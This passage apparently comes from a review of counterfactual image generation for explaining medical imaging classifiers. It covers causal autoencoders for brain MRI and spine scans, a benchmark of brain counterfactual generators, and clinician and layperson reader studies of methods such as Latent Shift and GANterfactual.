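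Suppose one entry of the code tracks the size of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. This entry rises by 0.02 per year of age and by 0.3 with alcohol use disorder, and the patients are on average ten years older than the controls. The raw difference in means is 0.3 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.5. A model that includes both age and diagnosis separates the 0.3 for the disorder from the 0.2 for age.

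Suppose a patient aged 60 has an entry of 1.7. If the constant is zero, the model predicts 0.02 × 60 + 0.3 = 1.5, so the remaining 0.2 is particular to this patient. Without the disorder, the entry becomes 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. Subtracting the raw difference would give 1.2, which would also make the ventricles look ten years younger.

Peng and colleagues fitted their model to 826 scans from 421 people, 199 of whom had alcohol use disorder. The variables were age, diagnosis and the volumes of three brain regions that earlier research had found to be smaller in people with the disorder. Because the linear model includes the volumes, the diagnosis row of B contains only the effects that the volumes do not explain. To show the full effect of the disorder, one has to switch the diagnosis, use the diagram to recompute the volumes, and enter all the new values in P̂.

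The five variables do not include sex. Scaling every brain to a common template removes differences in head size, but other differences between men and women could remain in the effect of the diagnosis. The linear model also applies the same effect to everyone, so it can't describe a disease that takes different forms.

There is little evidence that the edits are correct. In the published example, changing the age visibly altered the ventricles, as expected, and changing the diagnosis made subtle changes across the brain. The main numerical test compared the volumes of 24 brain regions in generated and real scans. Half of the regions differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations, which suggests that the generated brains are fairly realistic but doesn't test the estimated effect of alcohol.

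### A check against real ageing

With age, researchers can sometimes see what happened later. Zhang, Fuggle and colleagues (2026), in *From Baseline to Follow-Up*, trained a causal variational autoencoder on 3,743 low-dose X-ray scans of the lower spine from UK Biobank. They used an algorithm to propose causal links between age, sex, height, weight and three measurements of the vertebrae, within limits they had set. For example, body size could affect the vertebrae but not the reverse.

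For 319 people with a second scan, the model predicted the new measurements from the first scan, with the age changed to that at the second visit. The predictions explained 92% of the variation between people in vertebral width, 85% in height and 93% in area. Vertebrae change very little in a few years, so repeating each person's first measurement might have done about as well. The paper does not report that comparison.

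Predicting the change itself is harder. The model got its direction right for 61.5% of people, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of the true changes were close to zero, so small errors could reverse the sign. The predicted measurements also come from the equations that link age to the vertebrae, not from the decoded images, so this test provides little evidence about whether the images aged correctly. The vertebral edges were somewhat less sharp in the reconstructions. The researchers also list unmeasured confounding as a limitation.

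### Accurate changes in blurred brains

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation*, compared six generators on scans from ADNI, a large study of Alzheimer's disease. Each generator received a scan and the volumes of seven brain regions, and had to redraw the brain with one volume changed. Four of the measures test different parts of the task:

- **Composition** is how well the image survives a pass through the model when nobody has asked for a change.
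- **Reversibility** is how closely the image returns to the original after a change and its reversal.
- **Effectiveness** is how close the changed region comes to the requested volume.
- **Minimality** is how little the other regions change.

No single measure is enough. A program that always returned the original scan would have perfect composition, reversibility and minimality, but no effectiveness. A program that ignored the patient's scan and drew an average brain with the requested volume could have perfect effectiveness.

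These are the errors for four of the generators. The last column comes from a test on people aged 12 to 28, whereas the training scans came from people aged 55 to 96.

| Generator | Composition | Reversibility | Frontal lobe volume | Ventricle volume | Ventricle volume, younger people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain variational autoencoder | 0.115 | 0.130 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.488 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.065 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
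| Autoencoder with linear model | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.096 |
| HA-GAN | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.041 | 0.112 | 0.443 |

The plain autoencoder made the most accurate changes in all seven regions, but its brain images were blurred and had lost fine anatomy. This is probably partly because of how the researchers measured volume. A separate program outlined each region, and a blurred boundary can still be in the right place. For example, if the edge of a ventricle should be at 20 mm and the decoder draws a gradual ramp in brightness from 17 to 23 mm, a program that puts the boundary halfway up the ramp will place it at 20 mm. The measured volume is then correct even though the edge is blurred.

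The small code may also help. It gives the decoder little information about the patient's anatomy, so the decoder has to rely on the requested volumes to set the size of each region. The hierarchical autoencoder stores detail at several resolutions, which lets it reproduce the original almost perfectly. But some of that detail also describes the region's original size, which may limit the requested change.

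The plain autoencoder was much less accurate on the younger group than on the older one, and its error for the ventricles was 17 times as large. The version with a linear model, which follows the method of Peng and colleagues, did about as well on both groups.

Sun and colleagues conclude that all six generators did poorly on minimality, but some of the errors behind this conclusion are hard to believe. They scaled the volumes to run from −1 to 1, so an error should not normally exceed 2. Yet after a change to the frontal lobe, they report errors of 6.9 for the plain autoencoder and 7.1 for the hierarchical one in the insula, a small region deep in the brain. These errors look more like a scaling mistake than unwanted changes to the brain, because they are so large and so similar in two very different models.

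The difference images are better evidence of side effects. In one example, a change that shrank the parietal lobe also enlarged the frontal lobe next to it. How much of this counts as an error depends on the causal diagram. This study's diagram has no arrows between brain regions, so any change in a neighbouring region counts as an error, even where the two regions usually grow or shrink together.

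## Studies with clinicians and other readers

A counterfactual image can pass every test with a classifier and still mislead the person looking at it. Researchers have asked readers whether they believe a prediction, whether they can guess a classifier's output, whether an image looks real and which disease it shows. None of the studies below used a mean-difference vector from a variational autoencoder. How well their results apply to that method depends largely on whether the classifier was used in generating the images.

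### Radiologists rating a classifier's predictions

Cohen and colleagues tested Latent Shift with two radiologists, one with 2 years of experience and one with 12, whose initials match a co-author's. The method generated images by moving each patient's code in a plain autoencoder along the classifier's gradient. The radiologists saw 240 NIH X-rays, 40 for each of six findings, and the classifier had predicted the finding in all of them. Half of the predictions were false positives, where the classifier gave a probability above 50% but the image was labeled negative.

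Each radiologist saw every X-ray twice, once with three gradient heatmaps and once with a Latent Shift heatmap and a short animation. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the prediction and whether the model was using the correct feature.

A good explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones. With Latent Shift, radiologists' confidence in true positives was 0.15 points higher than with the heatmaps (p = 0.01). Their confidence in false positives was 0.04 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57). Cohen and colleagues had expected lower scores for the false positives, and they say the result raises concerns about overconfidence. They add that some labels may have been wrong, in which case the radiologists may have been right to believe the classifier.

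The difference between the two changes is only 0.11 points, and it matters more than either change alone. Given 240 ratings in each group and the reported standard deviations of about 1, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is roughly −0.07 to 0.29. The study therefore doesn't show that Latent Shift helped the radiologists tell right predictions from wrong ones. The interval is also probably too narrow, because all the ratings came from two people. The study had no condition without an explanation, so the heatmaps themselves may have raised or lowered confidence.

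### What the radiologists noticed

The radiologists' written comments are more informative than the ratings. One radiologist found Latent Shift more intuitive and thought it usually showed the classifier using the right feature, except for pneumothorax. The same radiologist noticed that the classifier often seemed to look at the borders of an abnormality, or at everything else, such as the opposite lung, and suggested that the model might have a different style of interpretation.

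The heatmap may mark the borders simply because a shrinking mass, like a growing heart, changes mostly along its outline. This would happen even if the classifier responded to the whole mass. Images made with a mean-difference vector would have the same problem.

The other radiologist was sure that the model sometimes predicted a pneumothorax "just because there is a chest tube". That is plausible, and an explanation should expose this kind of shortcut. But the radiologist thought that the model struggled with pneumothorax under both kinds of explanation, so Latent Shift may not be what led to this conclusion. Cohen and colleagues do not report rerunning the classifier with the tubes removed from the images. They suggest that the classifier's 224 × 224 pixel input was too coarse to show the fine signs at the edge of the lung.

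*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) reports the same experiment again, with separate results for each finding. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for true positives and fell by 0.15 for false positives. For atelectasis, the changes were +0.23 and −0.03. Each figure comes from 40 ratings. If these ratings varied as much as the full set did, the gap of 0.40 for masses has a standard error of about 0.22. That gap is also the largest of six, so it could be due to chance.

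The follow-up describes one convincing case, in which the classifier sometimes confused a mass with a port, a device implanted under the skin to give drugs. The animation shrank the port, so a radiologist could see that the prediction did not come from a mass. A mean-difference vector for masses might also shrink ports, since many cancer patients have them, but that would not be evidence about the classifier.

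Some generators make it harder to discover what a classifier depends on. Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, trained a conditional GAN to alter a chest X-ray until the classifier's output changed by a requested amount. To keep the GAN from losing pacemakers and other devices, they added an object detector to the training loss. This keeps the patient recognisable, but the generator may leave a chest tube in place even if the classifier depends on it. They report that their images agreed with measurements doctors use for the diseases. This suggests that the images depict the diseases correctly, but it doesn't show what a reader would conclude about the classifier.

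### Why higher confidence can do harm

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of patients who have a disease and 20% of those who don't. If 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 40 people correctly and 190 wrongly. Suppose an explanation then persuades a doctor to accept an extra 5% of both the correct and the wrong flags. The doctor makes 2 more correct diagnoses and 9 or 10 more false ones. The explanation would help only if it made the doctor more sceptical of the wrong flags.

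Images made with a mean-difference vector may be especially likely to cause overconfidence, though none of these studies tested this. Such images tend to show typical signs of the disease. If a classifier flags a healthy patient because of an irrelevant mark on the film, moving the image along the vector could still show convincing changes in the lungs. A doctor who took these changes for the classifier's reasons would be reassured, even though the classifier had no influence on the images.

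People can also be confident about generated images without reading them well. For *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 26 medical students and 16 doctors online. A hierarchical variational autoencoder combined with a causal model had generated versions of real X-rays that showed a healthy chest, pneumonia or an effusion. In each of 18 trials, participants saw a real X-ray and two generated versions of it, and had to choose the version that showed a named condition.

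Participants answered by moving a slider between the two images. On average, they placed it 67% of the way toward the correct image, where 50% would mean no preference. Their average confidence was 4.68 out of 6, and more confident participants were not significantly more accurate. In a separate task, they diagnosed real images more accurately than generated ones.

This generator is more closely related to the plain variational autoencoder than are the GANs and diffusion models in most other reader studies. The result suggests that non-specialists may have trouble recognising a disease in such images, and the blur in a plain autoencoder's images could make this worse. But Mohr and colleagues studied the images as teaching material, and their study had no diagnostic classifier for participants to understand.

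### Predicting what a classifier will answer

Laypeople did much better with counterfactuals in an earlier experiment. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, analysed the answers of 118 people recruited online, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person predicted whether a classifier would detect pneumonia in each of 12 chest X-rays. The classifier was wrong about half of them.

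Participants in three groups could move a slider to blend each X-ray into an explanation. The first group saw a counterfactual image. The second saw a map from LIME, which highlights the patches that most affect the classifier's output, and the third saw a map from LRP, which traces the output back through the network to the pixels. The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's answers far more accurately than the other two. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a random member of this group would outscore a random member of either other group about 85% of the time. The counterfactual group was also more confident, but only in its correct predictions.

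However, the counterfactuals revealed part of the answer, because a counterfactual is designed to move an image away from the classifier's current prediction. If the lungs clear as the slider moves, the classifier must have predicted "pneumonia", and a participant can work this out without knowing which feature the classifier uses.

Participants also described the classifier's reasoning in their own words, and the counterfactual group again scored higher. Mertes and colleagues gave points for mentioning opacity, the white haze of pneumonia, because the classifier was trained on labels for lung opacity. A participant who only described the haze in the altered image would score well even if the classifier relied on something else.

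People can also predict a classifier's answer without knowing whether to believe it. The counterfactual group trusted the classifier more than the LRP group did, even though it had been wrong about half of the X-rays. They also felt better able to detect pneumonia in the future, but the study did not test whether they were.

The generator was a CycleGAN with an extra training loss that pushed the classifier toward the opposite answer. It changed the classifier's answer for 95% of images, compared with 38% for an ordinary CycleGAN that only translated between the two classes. Mertes and colleagues argue that the ordinary version does not explain the classifier, because the classifier may not use every feature that distinguishes the classes. The same objection applies to a mean-difference vector.

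Such a vector might still do well in their prediction task. Researchers would have to decide for each X-ray whether to add or remove the disease. If they based this choice on the classifier's answer, participants could infer the answer from the direction of the change.

### Looking real and being useful

Many recent studies test whether experts can tell generated images from real ones. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) erased lesions from mammograms using a diffusion model trained on images of healthy breasts. The model redrew the tissue inside a box around each lesion and left the rest of the image unchanged.

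A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 of these images and 30 real healthy mammograms, without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale for realism, both kinds often got a 2 or 3, and the generated images scored slightly lower. Ratings of how healthy the tissue in the box looked were mostly 3 or 4, and the real images again scored slightly higher. The radiologist complained of low contrast and cropped breasts in the original dataset, which may explain why even the real mammograms scored poorly.

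In a second test, which included no real images, six other radiologists rated 100 generated images, with two or three rating each image. They found the new tissue less convincing when it replaced a large lesion.

Garcia and colleagues wanted extra training data, and no classifier influenced how the model redrew the tissue. As with a mean-difference vector, even perfect realism scores would therefore not show which features a classifier uses.

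Running the classifier on both versions of each mammogram would help show whether it relies on the lesion. Only the box differs between them, so a prediction that stayed high would suggest that the classifier was responding to something outside the lesion. Garcia and colleagues left out this kind of comparison because they thought it would reveal little about what the classifier had learned.

Making an image more realistic can make it worse evidence about a classifier. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, used a diffusion model to add or remove signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick out the generated photograph from groups of three. They were right 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The ophthalmologists were right 90% of the time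 when the generated photographs came from an older method that edits pixels without a diffusion model.

Five ophthalmologists then graded 20 real and 20 generated photographs for disease. They graded 81% of the real ones and 78% of the generated ones correctly. This is good evidence that the generated lesions were recognisable, although the researchers had used only images that had fooled more than five people in the first test.

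But when an ordinary classifier's gradients alone guided the diffusion model, the lesions added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. To make the lesions clear, the researchers had to combine these gradients with those of a second, less accurate classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. The lesions in the final images are therefore partly evidence about the second classifier.

An image can also be useful without looking real, as when a blurred traversal correctly shows that a heart is growing. But the blur still distracts a viewer who compares the traversal with a sharp original. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, once radiologists could compare generated X-rays with real ones, they recognised most of the generated ones they had previously missed. This is another reason to show the traversal beside the unshifted reconstruction.

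### Using generated images to find shortcuts

The closest reader test of a fixed direction used MoPaDi, the system for microscope images. For its simplest version, Žigutytė and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the autoencoder's codes and moved every image along the classifier's weights. Three pathologists and a trainee reviewed 30 image series running between healthy and cancerous bowel tissue. They saw mucus-producing cells disappear and abnormal nuclei appear as the images moved toward cancer, and the reverse as they moved toward health.

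This shows that experts can recognise a disease when images are moved along a direction that is the same for every patient. However, the decoder was a diffusion model, and a plain variational autoencoder might blur such small structures beyond recognition. The direction also came from the classifier being explained, and the reviewers used a prepared checklist and knew which image was the original.

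MoPaDi also gives a rare example of people spotting a possible shortcut in the images, the colour changes in the main bowel cancer test. Colour turned out to have a much smaller effect than tissue structure, but someone who had only looked at the images could easily have overestimated its effect.

*Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review, describes a similar use of a GAN called StylEx. StylEx finds visual attributes in eye photographs and chest X-rays that are linked to a classifier's predictions, and experts then suggest what those attributes might mean. According to the review, the method can generate hypotheses but cannot establish causes.

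Xing et al. and Cooke et al. found shortcuts by running classifiers on the edited X-rays, not by asking readers to spot them. The 2026 journal version of *RoentMod* adds a test that mixed edited images with real follow-up X-rays, and readers judged 97% of 504 edited images realistic. However, Cooke et al. warn that edits may include changes that affect a classifier but are too subtle for people to see. *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* recommends checking altered images for unintended changes, but a visual check would miss these subtle ones.

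A direct test of whether images help people find shortcuts would use two classifiers, one trained to rely on chest tubes and one trained not to. Radiologists would look at explanations of both and try to identify the faulty one. Latent Shift could produce different images for the two classifiers, which the radiologists could compare. A mean-difference vector would produce the same images for both, so they would have to guess unless they also saw how each classifier's output changed along the traversal.
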